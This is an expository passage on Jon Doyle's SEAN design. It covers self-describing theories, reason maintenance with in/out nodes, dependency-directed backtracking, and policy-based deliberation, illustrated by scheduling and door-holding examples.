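FOL can also reason about itself. Doyle nevertheless grouped it with other work that let programs refer to themselves without explaining how to use that ability. He intended his thesis to provide that explanation.

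### From theories of theories to ME

Doyle developed the program's description of itself through a series of increasingly specific theories. The first, THEORY, describes what all theories have in common. One of its axioms is that every theory has a language, a simulation structure, a set of facts and a parent. Its functions are attached to the Lisp procedures that read these parts from memory, so the program can look up the facts of ADDER by reasoning with THEORY.

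A theory about a particular theory goes into more detail. THEORY-OF-ADDER, for example, contains the statement

INDIVIDUAL-CONSTANT("A1", LANGUAGE(ADDER))

which means that the symbol A1 is a constant in ADDER's language. The program could put such statements in ADDER itself, but it must not generate them automatically. Each new statement would call for another statement describing it, and the process would never end.

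Virtual copying also has its own theory. To copy the constant A1 from ADDER to T-1, the program first forms the statement that A1 is a constant of ADDER. It then substitutes T-1 for ADDER and treats the result as an instruction to create the constant. This is the kind of reflection FOL uses, which moves from symbols up to a statement about them and back down. Doyle gave an axiom for this rule but warned that it was "not quite correct or complete".

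Because statements can mention symbols, SDL might also be able to express that a name refers to nothing. If a description of wheels includes a tire, the absence of a tire in the description of one wheel might only mean that the program has no information about it. Doyle suggested the statement

¬∃x ATTACHED([TIRE WHEEL-1], x, WHEEL-1)

to mean that WHEEL-1 definitely has no tire. He wondered whether the same method could handle "Pegasus does not exist", with one statement about a theory of the real world and another about a theory of mythology, but he had not explored it in detail.

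The PERSON theory describes the general structure of a program such as SEAN. It has constants for the sets of theories, beliefs, desires, intentions and procedures, and whatever contents are typical of all persons. ME, the program's theory of itself, is a modified copy of PERSON. It contains a constant, also named ME, whose attachment is the theory itself. The theory ME is the parent of both PERSON and itself.

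Doyle saw no inherent difficulty in ME being a copy of PERSON while PERSON is one of ME's parts, though this seems odd. He explained, in discussing objects whose definitions mention each other, that a theory's parts are copies of the prototypes and not the prototypes themselves. The containment also works through names. The constant ME only points to a data structure that already exists, just as a library catalogue can have an entry for itself without containing a second catalogue. Stating that ME is a copy of PERSON lets the program infer PERSON's statements in ME, which adds a limited number of statements because PERSON is a short, general description.

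If PERSON contained a full copy of ME as one of its parts, ME would contain a copy of PERSON, which would contain a copy of ME, and so on. A program that stored all its copies, as SEAN did, would run out of memory. Doyle thought that PERSON should mention a ME symbol, but he had not worked out this detail. SDL has a method that might work, since the theory T-1 has its own constant that refers to T-1. If the symbol ME in each copy of PERSON referred to that copy in the same way, no copy would have to contain another. This would prevent the endless copying, but it would not settle whether a program can hold statements about its own beliefs without contradiction.

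### How a concept becomes a belief or a desire

ME turns concepts into attitudes with statements such as BELIEF(R1), DESIRE(R2) and INTENTION(R3), where R1, R2 and R3 are copies of the concept Raining. These statements look alike, but the program uses them differently. From BELIEF(R1) it infers

VC(ME, R1)

so ME becomes a virtual copy of R1 and inherits everything in it. If the concept includes the statement that the streets are wet, the program now holds that the streets are wet. It draws no such conclusion from DESIRE(R2). In SDL, then, the program believes a description when it takes the description's contents into its theory of itself.

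The separate copies do the same job as the separate adders in QUADRUPLER. A program that wants light rain can add this detail to R2 without changing its belief about the rain that is falling. Since the copies share a prototype, the program can also recognise that R1 and R3 describe the same state of affairs and that the rain it intended to bring about has arrived. Doyle was not sure that the copies were necessary and left the question for further study.

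The rule that makes ME a copy of a belief also lets the program take on several attitudes at once. A plan in SEAN is a theory that can contain desires, intentions and assumptions. When the program adopts a plan, it makes ME a virtual copy of the plan, so these attitudes become the program's own. The program holds them until it finishes or abandons the intention that the plan serves.

### Other people as modified copies

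Doyle proposed that the program could copy ME, the description of its own mind, to describe other people when conversing or planning with them. In each person's copy, it would change the beliefs, desires, values and skills that differ from its own. He thought it clearest to keep what people have in common in the theory PERSON and derive each individual from it. Further copies could describe the same person at different times. The program could also keep a description of an ideal version of itself and consult it as a conscience when making decisions.

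To predict what a person will do, the program would run a simulation. Suppose it knows that a door is locked and that a visitor thinks the door is open. It makes a copy of ME for the visitor, and in the copy it cancels the belief that the door is locked and adds the belief that it is open. SEAN's symbol I normally refers to ME, but during the simulation the program makes it refer to the visitor's copy. The program then works through the visitor's intentions. For a step such as walking to the door, it uses its description of the step's effects to work out what would follow, without carrying the step out. It predicts that the visitor will walk to the door and try to go through it.

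Wilks and Bien (1983), in *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, proposed a similar method for programs that understand language. A program should assume that another person shares its view of something unless it has explicit evidence to the contrary. In their example, a program believes that a man named Frank is a human and an alcoholic. It has evidence that Frank thinks he is a robot and only a social drinker, so it records those beliefs separately. Frank has never mentioned how many hands he has, so the program assumes he shares its belief that he has two.

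They used a short dialogue to show why a program must keep such views apart. A user mentions that Frank is coming tomorrow, and the program replies that perhaps it should leave, because the news is a warning when it comes from that user. When the user asks whether Frank dislikes it, the program answers that it doesn't know, but that the user thinks so. To give the first reply, the program consults its view of the user's view of what Frank thinks of it. For the second, it consults its own view of what Frank thinks of it and finds no information.

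A default of this kind can attribute too much. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, a man at a party sees a woman with a clear drink and an olive. He knows that she never drinks alcohol, but he asks his neighbour who the woman "drinking the martini" is, because he expects the neighbour not to know this. If he had copied his own beliefs, he would have assumed that the neighbour knew it too. The program therefore needs to distinguish common knowledge from knowledge that few people have. Wilks and Bien made a start by storing common facts, such as that the earth is round, in a description of an educated human. PERSON has a similar role in SEAN. A copy of PERSON leaves out the program's private knowledge. If the program copies ME instead, it has to cancel whatever the other person doesn't know.

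Neither proposal had a working program. Wilks and Bien were still programming theirs, and Doyle listed his among topics for future research. He did not know how a program would develop its general theory of persons from its models of itself and others.

### Does one language require one logic?

Doyle chose first-order logic as the basis of SDL because it was the best understood formal language, but he called the choice inessential. By 1983 he had dropped the requirement. In *Admissible State Semantics for Representational Systems*, Doyle (1983) wrote that translating a representation system into logic often adds unnecessary detail and complexity. In *A Society of Mind*, he kept the copying and the naming but left the choice of language open.

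That paper divides a mind into subagents, each of which makes statements. A state of the mind is a set S of pairs, and the pair (a, c) in S means that subagent a makes the statement c. A subagent can make statements about what other subagents state, so if [b, c] stands for "b states c", then (a, [b, c]) means that a attributes c to b. Doyle wrote a's view of b as ⟨a, b⟩ and treated this view as one more subagent, with the rule

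(a, [b, c]) ∈ S if and only if (⟨a, b⟩, c) ∈ S

The rule does not require (b, c) to be in S, so subagent a can be wrong about b, or know only some of what b states, even though both are parts of the same mind. In this notation, b is a virtual copy of a if b makes every statement that it thinks a makes. Writing the contents as logical sentences gives a system much like FOL, and writing them as Lisp expressions gives one close to CONLAN, the constraint language of Gerald Sussman and Guy Steele. On this account, these systems share the way their parts refer to each other, and logic is one of several languages for writing the contents.

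The main benefit of a single language is that the same operations work on everything the program can describe. Copying with exceptions works equally well for an adder, a plan for dinner and a model of another person. A single statement can also mention several attitudes. For example, a policy of dropping an intention once the program believes that the aim has been achieved must mention both the intention and the belief.

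Even when one language describes every attitude, different attitudes can allow different inferences. Someone who believes that a medicine is bitter, and that bitter things are unpleasant, should believe that the medicine is unpleasant. Desire does not extend to known consequences in this way. Someone who wants to take the medicine, and believes it will leave a bitter taste, need not want that taste. Obligation seems to differ from both. Doyle pointed out that a person who is obliged to visit MIT is also obliged to visit Massachusetts, since MIT is there.

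Doyle raised a related doubt about his own design. He had treated SEAN's desires and intentions as beliefs about its desires and intentions, so that the RMS could handle all of them with one logic of belief, but he suspected that this was a mistake. A person who looks at how much he has just eaten may conclude that he must have been very hungry. He could be wrong, in which case he has a belief about a desire he never had. The belief also rests entirely on other beliefs, about what he ate, while a desire usually rests on other desires as well, unless it is a basic one.

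SDL's own rules make the problem worse. Suppose the program forms a concept, Q, that contains the statement DESIRE(F), where F describes the program eating some food. If it comes to believe Q, it makes ME a virtual copy of Q, so ME then contains DESIRE(F). But SEAN represents its actual desires as statements of this form in ME, and it acts on what it finds there. The program would therefore give itself a desire for food by wrongly concluding that it already had one. SDL cannot simply drop the rule, because SEAN relies on the same kind of copying to adopt the desires and intentions in a plan.

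Doyle guessed that the error lay mainly in his interpretation. He suggested treating DESIRE(F) in ME as the desire itself, and changing the RMS so that it follows a different logic for each attitude. The attitudes would then share a language but not a logic, which fits the examples of the medicine and the visit to MIT. The program would still need a way, which Doyle did not specify, to believe that it has a desire without acquiring that desire. One option would be to keep Q's statements about attitudes out of ME.

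## How does a program record the reasons for its beliefs and actions?

SEAN holds each belief, desire or intention stated in ME only while it has an acceptable reason for it. Doyle's principle was that "rational thought is a process of constructing reasons for attitudes." SEAN stores the reasons, and the Reason Maintenance System (RMS) uses them to determine which attitudes SEAN holds at any moment.

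RMS is a revision of the Truth Maintenance System (TMS), which Doyle wrote for his master's thesis and described in print in 1979. He changed the name because the system has nothing to do with truth, and later called the new name "less deceptive" (Doyle 1983). In *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the systems that followed, McAllester (1990) judged that the influential idea was a separate module that keeps track of beliefs for any problem-solving program, rather than any particular mechanism.

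### Nodes and justifications

RMS uses two data structures, nodes and justifications. A node represents something the program might believe, called the node's content. A justification records one inference in support of a node. RMS never examines the content, so it works the same way for beliefs about horses and beliefs about plans.

A node is *in* if the program currently has an acceptable reason for it, and *out* if it has none. A node can be *out* without its content being false. If a program has no information about the weather, both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are *out*. If it has acceptable reasons for both, both are *in*, and the program has an inconsistency to resolve.

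The main kind of justification is the support-list justification, which has the form

(SL inlist outlist)

It is valid when every node in the inlist is *in* and every node in the outlist is *out*. A node is *in* when at least one of its justifications is valid. This form covers three cases:

- If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, and the node is a premise.
- If only the outlist is empty, the justification records an ordinary deduction from the nodes in the inlist.
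- If the outlist contains any nodes, the justified node is an assumption, which the program holds partly because it does not believe something else.

The outlist makes the reasoning non-monotonic. The program only adds justifications, but a new one can bring a node *in* and so put other nodes *out*. No justification puts a node *out* directly, so to drop an assumption, the program has to find a reason to believe a node in the assumption's outlist.

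### A worked example

Doyle's example is an office program that schedules a meeting. It starts with three nodes:

| Node | Content | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| WED | The meeting is on Wednesday | (SL (NOT-WED)) |
| NOT-WED | The meeting is not on Wednesday | None yet |
| ONE-PM | The meeting is at 1 p.m. | (SL (RULE-A WED)) |

RULE-A is the node for a rule that, because of regular commitments, any Wednesday meeting must be at 1 p.m. NOT-WED has no justification, so it is *out*. That makes the justification for WED valid, and WED and ONE-PM are both *in*.

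The program then finds another engagement at 1 p.m. on Wednesday. RULE-B, a rule about clashes, uses the engagement's day and time to give NOT-WED a justification:

(SL (RULE-B DAY TIME))

NOT-WED comes *in*, so WED goes *out*, and ONE-PM goes *out* with it.

Suppose the program now learns that attendance at the other engagement is optional. It still has the right day and time, and the rule about clashes is still a good one, so it has no cause to give up RULE-B, DAY or TIME. It needs to reject this particular use of the rule. SEAN can do so because it represents each justification by a statement that it can argue against. For the clash, it creates two more nodes. CLASH has the content that the clash is a reason for NOT-WED, and DEFEATED has the content that this reason is defeated. The justifications are then:

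- for NOT-WED, (SL (CLASH RULE-B DAY TIME))
- for CLASH, (SL (DEFEATED))

SEAN therefore assumes that a reason is good until it finds a reason against it. When the program learns that attendance is optional, it justifies DEFEATED, and the meeting returns to Wednesday:

| Event | WED | ONE-PM | NOT-WED | CLASH | DEFEATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program assumes Wednesday | in | in | out | – | – |
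| It finds the other engagement | out | out | in | in | out |
| It learns that attendance is optional | in | in | out | out | in |

The reason for DEFEATED has its own pair of nodes, so the program can challenge that reason too. SEAN makes decisions by building arguments and counterarguments in this way.

When a new justification brings a node *in*, RMS re-examines only that node and the nodes whose status might depend on it. It marks all of these, then settles any marked node whose status it can determine from unmarked nodes alone, removes that node's mark and repeats these steps.

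### Why support must not run in a circle

A program can reach a state in which two beliefs support only each other. Doyle's example uses the equation X + Y = 4:

1. The program has an independent reason for X = 1, and it derives Y = 3 from this and the equation.
2. It loses that reason but gains an independent reason for Y = 3, from which it derives X = 1.
3. It then loses the independent reason for Y = 3.

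Each belief still has a justification that depends on the other, but the program no longer has any evidence for either. RMS requires every node that is *in* to have an argument that never leads back to the node itself. Neither belief has one, so RMS puts both *out*. If it only checked that each node had a valid justification, it would leave both *in*.

Other loops leave RMS with a choice. For example, a program might assume "to be" unless it believes "not to be", and "not to be" unless it believes "to be". RMS has to make one *in* and the other *out*, but the justifications do not determine which. Doyle planned for SEAN to deliberate about such choices, but the existing system made them at random. A node in its own outlist is worse, because it would have to be *in* exactly when it is *out*.

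### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

Suppose the scheduling program has assumed that the meeting is on Wednesday (WED), then that it is in the seminar room (ROOM), and finally that the canteen will provide lunch (LUNCH). It now learns that a class uses the seminar room at 1 p.m. every day (TAKEN). ONE-PM, ROOM and TAKEN together justify a node that the program has marked as a contradiction.

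A program that uses chronological backtracking, as Micro-Planner did, first undoes its most recent choice. It would look for another caterer, find the same contradiction and only then reconsider the room. Dependency-directed backtracking, which researchers at MIT had used in a program for analysing electronic circuits, follows the justifications instead. It traces the contradiction to ONE-PM, ROOM and TAKEN, and then traces ONE-PM to RULE-A and WED. Of these, only ROOM and WED are assumptions, so the program does not try changing the lunch.

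If the program decides to give up ROOM, it justifies the node in ROOM's outlist, NOT-ROOM, with

(SL (ONE-PM TAKEN))

ROOM then goes *out*, and so does the contradiction. The program also has a record of why it gave up the room. If it later moves the meeting to Thursday morning, ONE-PM goes *out*, NOT-ROOM loses its support and ROOM comes back *in*. Doyle contrasted this with the usual approach, in which a program removed an assumption without recording why and had to restore it in a separate step.

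The program may also need to remember that WED and ROOM conflict, even after it has dropped one of them. RMS records such facts with a second form of justification, the conditional-proof justification. It works like a proof that assumes A, uses "A implies B" and "B implies C" to derive C, and concludes that A implies C. That conclusion depends on the two implications but not on A. Similarly, the fact that WED and ROOM lead to a contradiction depends on RULE-A and TAKEN, but not on WED or ROOM. RMS can easily check a conditional proof only while its hypotheses hold, so it replaces each conditional proof with a support-list justification that gives the support at that time, apart from the hypotheses. Doyle left open how accurate this approximation is.

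In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), Johan de Kleer used a small artificial puzzle to count how much work a program can save by recording its reasons. The program has to choose 0 or 1 for each of x, y and z, then apply the same slow function to each to get a, b and c. The choices must make a different from b and b different from c. Testing all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow computations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, because it keeps the values for x and y while it varies z.

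The first combination, in which x, y and z are all 0, fails because x and y make a equal to b. Chronological backtracking next changes z to 1, which cannot help. A program with dependency records goes back to y instead. It also stores "x = 0 and y = 0" as a set of assumptions that it must not combine again, which de Kleer called a "nogood" set. Because it keeps the results of earlier computations, it needs only six computations, one for each value of each variable. All the methods find the same two solutions.

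Tracing a contradiction narrows down the candidates but does not determine which one is wrong. In the scheduling example, the program could change the day or the room. Going back to an early choice can also discard useful work the program has done since. In *Dynamic Backtracking*, Ginsberg proposed avoiding this by moving the choice later in the search.

### Later alternatives to Doyle's design

De Kleer's more basic complaint about systems like the TMS was that they keep only one consistent set of beliefs *in* at a time. One of his programs had to work out the purpose of a circuit from its diagram by comparing several interpretations, and a TMS would have had to switch between them. His alternative system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. The label for ONE-PM would contain the set {WED}, and the label for the contradiction would contain {WED, ROOM}.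 A program could then compare a Wednesday meeting in another room with a meeting in the seminar room on another day, without changing the status of any node.

However, the number of sets in a label can grow exponentially. McAllester pointed out that a simpler method, which works out the consequences of one set of premises at a time, takes time for each query proportional to the size of the problem. He thought de Kleer's method was faster in applications where the labels stay small.

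McAllester also reported that most practical applications, such as fault diagnosis, used monotonic systems, which have nothing like an outlist. Many of these systems store general constraints, such as "if the spark plug is sparking, then the rotor is turning". From this constraint, a program can also conclude that if the rotor is not turning, the plug is not sparking.

Doyle objected to recording inferences as implications in an early system of McAllester's. If a program infers B from A and then finds that B is false, an implication from A to B allows it to conclude that A is false. A record of the inference does not allow that conclusion, because the inference may have been poor. The two men were partly describing different things. A constraint such as an implication is the better form for a fact about engines, but a program that reviews its own reasoning needs a record of the inferences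 it actually made.

### Reasons for desires and intentions

Doyle treated SEAN's desires and intentions as beliefs about desires and intentions, so RMS applies the same rules to them. A reason for a desire can mention other desires, intentions and beliefs. A reason for an intention can mention desires, beliefs and the program's values.

This offers a way to deal with the robot that sets out to rob a bank and trips over a pot of gold. The robot could give its intention to rob the bank the justification

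(SL (WANT-MONEY) (HAVE-MONEY))

When it finds the gold, HAVE-MONEY comes *in* and the intention goes *out*.

SEAN similarly uses outlists to drop a plan's contents. The justification for making ME a virtual copy of the plan depends on the plan's intention being unfinished, so the copy goes *out* once SEAN finishes or abandons that intention.

Doyle found a case that this scheme does not handle well. His plan for checking whether he had turned off the lights in his dormitory room was to open the door, look inside and close the door. He achieved its purpose as soon as he looked. Closing the door serves another purpose, discouraging robbers, so SEAN would leave the door open if it dropped the plan at that point. Doyle considered putting a reason for the last step into the plan, but that reason would presumably lapse with the rest of the plan. He suggested distinguishing between satisfying an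 intention and finishing it, and left the details for later work.

### From an action back to its purpose

SEAN's interpreter also records what it does. When it acts on an intention, it adds statements of these forms to ME:

ACTION(procedure, arguments)

REALIZES(realization record, intention)

PRECEDING-ACTION(earlier record, later record)

The ACTION statement is the realization record, which identifies the procedure SEAN ran and the values it used. The REALIZES statement links the record to the intention behind the action, and PRECEDING-ACTION gives the order of two actions.

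RMS keeps reasons for these statements too. The only support for a realization record is that the interpreter made it, since SEAN does not infer the record from other beliefs. The justification for the REALIZES statement also includes the decision by which SEAN chose the procedure. Any conclusion SEAN draws from the action has the realization record in its inlist. If SEAN later decides that it only imagined the action, it can give up the record, and the conclusions that depend on the record go *out*.

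Suppose that the scheduling program were built like SEAN and someone asked it, "Why did you tell the staff to come at 1 p.m. on Wednesday?" It could find the answer as follows:

1. It searches ME for the action and finds a realization record for SEND-NOTICE, with the staff, the day and the time as arguments.
2. The REALIZES statement leads to the intention to tell the staff when the meeting is. Its justification leads to the decision to send a notice rather than telephone everyone.
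3. The justification for that intention leads to a plan for holding meetings, which the program adopted because it intended to hold this one.
4. The justification for the intention to hold the meeting leads to a desire to settle the budget.
5. To explain the time, the program follows the reasons for ONE-PM to RULE-A and WED. WED is an assumption, and the reason against it was defeated because attendance at the other engagement is optional.

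The program can therefore answer that it wanted to settle the budget, and that it assumed Wednesday because it had no good reason against that day. It can give more or less detail by following the reasons further or stopping sooner. It cannot explain every step this way, because it keeps no realization records for the actions that one primitive takes inside another. The records also take up space, and Doyle guessed off-hand that a program like SEAN might need about 100 times as much space as a traditional one.

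### Reconstructing past states of mind

An explanation of a past action should give the reasons that the program had at the time, but SEAN's justifications carry no times. Doyle (1976), in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, had already described the dependencies between pieces of knowledge as "time-independent". The program doesn't need times to work out what to believe now, since ONE-PM follows from WED regardless of when it made the inference. But suppose that the program sends its notice on the assumption that the meeting is on Wednesday, and that the director confirms the day an hour later. WED now has two valid justifications, and nothing in them shows which one the program had when it acted, so it might wrongly cite the director's confirmation as its reason.

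SEAN can sometimes recover the order of events from the way one reason defeats another. When a primitive updates a list, for example, it uses the realization record for the update both to justify the new list and to defeat the justification for the old one. After several updates, the program can follow this chain of defeats to work out which version came first. Doyle left it to later studies to develop such techniques. He also suspected that complete records of timing would be impossible on the parallel computers that intelligent programs might eventually need.

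Even with a time on every justification, a past state of mind could remain ambiguous. In the example of "to be" and "not to be", the same two justifications allow the program to hold either belief, so they may not change when it switches from one to the other. The program's later actions might show which belief it held, but Doyle called methods for judging this "completely unexplored". He compared the problem to a historian's, who has a full account of what President Nixon did and still cannot tell whether he was a criminal or a patriot defending his country's security.

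An obvious remedy is a complete log of every inference and action. Doyle rejected this because the log's entries would be beliefs about the past, which the program could come to doubt like any other belief. Another objection is that making an entry is itself an action, which would need its own entry, and so on without end. Doyle thought a program could avoid this if each entry also described the steps of recording it.

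## How does a program decide and act by consulting its description of itself?

SEAN uses the same records to explain past actions and to help choose the next one. To act, it looks up its desires and intentions in ME, finds procedures that could carry them out, and works out reasons for and against each choice. These steps require a more detailed self-description than most programs of the time had, beginning with what the program is trying to do.

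### Why "goal" is two things

AI researchers in the 1970s usually wrote that a program had "goals". Doyle complained that they used the word sometimes for desires and sometimes for intentions, and that he could find no discussion of which they meant. A desire has the form "condition X obtains", and anything that brings X about satisfies it. An intention is roughly "I take some action to bring about X, by carrying out this very intention". If a car's owner wants it clean and a storm washes it, the storm satisfies their desire, but they have not carried out an intention to wash the car.

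The difference between intentions and desires also affects how a program checks its progress. Doyle held that a program at least partly satisfies an intention by trying, even when the attempt fails, and can then form another intention of the same kind. Checking on an intention requires information about what the program did and why, while checking on a desire requires finding out what happened in the world.

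Desires have relative strengths, which influence the order in which the program forms intentions to pursue them. Intentions have no strength, although the program may intend to carry out one before another. Desires and intentions both have a separate property, tenacity, which is how strongly the program resists giving them up. A program could therefore give up a stronger desire more readily than a weaker one.

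The distinction is most useful when the program reviews the effects of its own actions:

| Effect | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Desired | The normal case of success | A lucky accident, which the program might learn to produce on purpose |
| Not desired | An action taken under compulsion | An error or side effect, which calls for a repair to the procedure |

For the robot that set out to rob a bank, the pot of gold was a lucky accident.

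Doyle admitted that the plans in his thesis do little to show why the distinction between desires and intentions matters, because nearly all of them proceed step by step through intentions. His best example is a hard problem with several possible solutions, such as achieving both A and B or achieving both C and D. A program that works only with intentions picks one pair and pursues it, but a program with desires can hold all four at once, so if it discovers something useful for C while working on A, it can use it.

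In SEAN, each desire or intention is a theory containing an aim, input and output variables, and a record of its progress. The aim can be any theory, such as ADDER, whose axiom is A1 + A2 = SUM. An intention with this aim is an intention to add if it supplies A1 and A2 and leaves SUM open, and an intention to subtract if it supplies SUM and A1 and leaves A2 open.

An intention starts as pending, becomes active when the interpreter works on it, and ends as finished. A pending intention is blocked while an input value is missing or another intention has to come first. The unblocked ones make up the "frontier", from which the interpreter normally picks its next task. Doyle called the blocked ones "blue sky" because the program will reach them only if everything before them goes well.

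### How policies express values

The intention "I intend to visit George whenever I am in New York" is conditional, so a program cannot carry it out in the same way as "I intend to visit George". Doyle called such an intention a policy, a term he took from Drew McDermott's problem-solving program NASL, and interpreted it as an intention to reason in a certain way. Whenever the program is in New York and deciding what to do, it will include a visit to George among its options and construct a reason for it.

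The program might also have a policy of buying books in New York. Neither policy forces it to act the moment it arrives. It can override both on this occasion and consider them again on the next. Doyle compared policies to what philosophers call prima facie obligations, which a person ought to fulfil unless something more important conflicts with them.

The action part of a policy uses a small vocabulary:

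- OPTION adds a possible choice.
- PRO gives a reason for an option or for another reason.
- CON gives a reason against an option or against another reason.
- PREFER makes any good reason for one option count against the reasons for another.
- DEFAULT supports an option as long as no other option has a good reason for it.

SEAN expresses its values through these actions, since valuing one thing over another means letting one kind of reason defeat another in certain circumstances. It also uses policies to express the strengths of its desires, the order of its intentions, and its preferences about which belief to give up when beliefs conflict. A policy that belongs to a plan lasts only as long as the plan, so it amounts to a temporary value, while a policy with unlimited scope is a permanent one.

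### Plans as partial states of mind

In many programs of the time, a plan was a set of goals with an order for achieving them. SEAN's plans contain desires, intentions and smaller plans, but also assumptions, policies and definitions of other plans that apply only while the main plan is running. Doyle therefore described a plan as a partial state of mind, which SEAN adds to ME for as long as it needs the plan.

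Doyle's example is a plan for cooking with grease. The usual plan for putting out a fire is to use water, which is dangerous on burning grease. The cooking plan therefore includes its own plan for putting out fires and a policy of preferring it to the usual one. If a fire starts, SEAN does not have to work out from scratch which fire plan suits the situation. Doyle compared this to training soldiers in advance, since they can hardly look up procedures in the field.

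Other plans include assumptions or rules of conduct. A plan for buying a house might include the assumption that the seller will sell once both sides agree on terms. A plan for giving a talk might include a rule to answer hard questions with "I don't know" rather than improvise.

A plan does not itself determine which intentions it can serve. For this, SEAN has method statements, such as

PLAN-METHOD(PREPARE-FOOD-AIM, COOK-THEN-WASH-PLAN, COOK-FOOD)

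which means that the plan of cooking and then washing the pots is a way of preparing food, and that cooking is its main step. Once the food is cooked, SEAN can go on to serve dinner and leave the washing-up until later. If a plan serves several purposes, each has its own method statement, which may name a different main step. A similar statement, PRIMITIVE-METHOD(aim, primitive), does the same for a primitive.

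Method statements are beliefs, so SEAN can assume them and later give them up. In normal operation, it relies on them to find a way to act. It may also have fuller specifications, of the form "if P holds before the plan runs and the plan ends, Q holds afterwards", but Doyle reserved these mainly for simulating and repairing plans. A false method statement could therefore lead SEAN to try a plan that does not serve its purpose.

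Finding the right method statement can also be difficult. An intention's aim may be worded differently from the method statement, and SEAN may need many inferences to recognise that one is a case of the other. Doyle left this part incomplete. He expected SEAN to use fast searches that miss some methods, slower ones that find more, and its full reasoning ability in hard cases.

### Reasoned deliberation, step by step

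Most decisions do not need much thought. When Doyle bought a can of tuna, he usually took the same brand as last time unless the prices had changed or something similar was on sale. To buy a car, he expected to talk to friends, read magazines and test several models. He called following a fixed routine "choosing" and used "deliberating" only for decisions in which the program consults its policies. SEAN can do either, and can turn a deliberation that always ends the same way into a routine.

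A careful deliberation works as follows:

1. SEAN forms an intention to make the decision. This intention names the missing part of another intention, such as its aim (what to do) or its method (how to do it).
2. It creates a deliberation record with places for the purpose, the options, the relevant policies, the reasons, any reflections on the process, and the outcome.
3. It searches its current intentions for policies that may be relevant, and forms an intention to apply each one.
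4. It reflects on how to proceed. It can apply another policy, settle on an option, delay the decision, reject it, or replace it with a better question.
5. If it applies a policy, it first checks whether the policy's condition holds. If so, it adds the options or reasons that the policy calls for.
6. It looks for policies about each new reason. These may produce reasons against that reason, and SEAN then looks for policies about those as well.
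7. It returns to step 4 until its reflection brings the deliberation to an end.

Doyle argued that step 6 must end because each further policy has to describe a longer chain of reasons against reasons, and the program has only finitely many policies. He conceded that this proof has gaps. For example, a policy of doubting every reason would also apply to the reasons it produced, so the chain would never end.

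At any point, SEAN can sort the options by the reasons that currently stand:

| | A reason for it stands | No reason for it stands |
|---|---|---|
| No reason against it stands | Acceptable | Undecided |
| A reason against it stands | In conflict | Unacceptable |

The basic rule is to take an acceptable option. If there are several, SEAN may take all of them when deciding which desires to pursue, but has to pick one, at random if necessary, when deciding what to work on next.

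This rule could produce hasty decisions, since the first option with any reason behind it would be chosen at once. Doyle cited Alfred P. Sloan Jr. of General Motors, who would not let his executives settle a question until they had argued about it, even if they all agreed. Doyle therefore proposed that SEAN take an option only if it is "defended", meaning that a reason against it once held and no longer does.

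### Robbie at the door

Robbie, a robot in one of Doyle's examples, is opening a door to walk through it when he sees a woman approaching. He can hold the door for her, or he can ignore her and let her open it herself. He thinks of three reasons in turn:

- Reason (a) is for holding the door: chivalry requires a gentleman to hold a door for a lady.
- Reason (b) is against acting on reason (a): the modern woman finds chivalry insulting.
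- Reason (c) is for holding the door: one should be polite to one's peers.

Each reason comes from a policy. The policy behind (b) applies to any reason that rests on the chivalry policy, so Robbie can find the policy behind (b) only after he has formed (a) and looked for policies about (a). The defeat uses the same Reason Maintenance System that tracks SEAN's beliefs.

In a footnote, Doyle imagined Robbie as a time traveller in the early twentieth century. Robbie might realise that the objection to chivalry does not hold there, which gives him a further reason, (d), against reason (b). With (b) defeated, (a) is valid again, and Robbie can act on it without thinking of (c).

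| Reasons found so far | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) | Basis for holding the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | valid | – | – | – | chivalry |
| (a), (b) | defeated | valid | – | – | none |
| (a), (b), (c) | defeated | valid | valid | – | politeness |
| (a), (b), (d) | valid | defeated | – | valid | chivalry |

Robbie holds the door in both periods, but for different reasons. If a man were approaching, the present-day Robbie would still hold the door because he is polite to all his peers, but the time traveller would have no reason to, because he acts only on chivalry.

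The example also shows why SEAN needs reasons about reasons. Reason (b) only removes one motive for helping the woman; it does not favour ignoring her. A program that adds up numerical weights would naturally represent (b) as a negative weight on holding the door, which politeness would then have to outweigh. In SEAN, (b) cancels (a) and does not affect (c).

After deciding to hold the door, Robbie still has to choose how to do it. His default is to hold it just long enough for the woman to reach it. He then recognises her as a friend he has not seen for some time. Renewing the friendship is a good reason to greet her and hold the door until she has passed through, and this reason defeats the default.

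Robbie's decision fails the test of being "defended" because Robbie never had a reason against holding the door. Statement (b) was a reason against (a), not against the option itself. If SEAN applied the test strictly, Robbie would still be deliberating. Doyle himself complained that the test was too weak, because it did not measure how thoroughly the program had searched for relevant policies. The thesis therefore has no satisfactory rule for when a program has deliberated enough.

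Doyle called this exchange of reasons "dialectical argumentation". The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1980) described much human decision-making in similar terms in a proposal for Doyle to continue the work there with McCarthy. The thesis, however, presents the method only as a design for programs.

### One cycle of the interpreter

Earlier planning programs such as STRIPS worked out a complete sequence of actions and handed it to a second program to carry out. If an action failed, the second program called the planner again. SEAN cannot separate planning from acting, because making a plan is a series of actions, some of which it may have to plan. It therefore plans a little, acts a little and checks the result.

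TORPID is the interpreter that does this most carefully. It has two parts. MACRO-TORPID is a plan, in the same language as SEAN's plans for cooking or giving talks, with eight steps:

1. Decide which desires to pursue, and form intentions from them.
2. Find the intentions on the frontier.
3. Choose one of them.
4. Find methods for carrying it out.
5. Choose one of the methods.
6. Mark the chosen intention as active.
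7. Carry it out, by running the method if it is a primitive or adopting it if it is a plan.
8. Continue, which normally means starting again with a new copy of MACRO-TORPID.

A plan is only a description, so something has to run it. MICRO-TORPID, a Lisp procedure of about a dozen lines, has roughly the same steps, with the usual choices built in. It works only on intentions from MACRO-TORPID, and it has no step for considering desires.

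Suppose that the program for scheduling meetings uses TORPID, that it has just started, and that it has no desires yet. The first cycle could go like this:

1. The user gives the program a single intention, to continue, and starts MICRO-TORPID. The default method for continuing is MACRO-TORPID, so MICRO-TORPID adds a copy of that plan to ME. Its eight steps are now intentions of the program.
2. MICRO-TORPID runs the first step, a deliberation about which desires to pursue. There are none, so it forms no intentions.
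3. It runs the second step and finds nothing on the frontier, because the remaining steps of MACRO-TORPID are still waiting for input. A policy for this situation favours a backup method, which is to ask the user for something to do. The user enters an intention to tell the staff when the meeting is.
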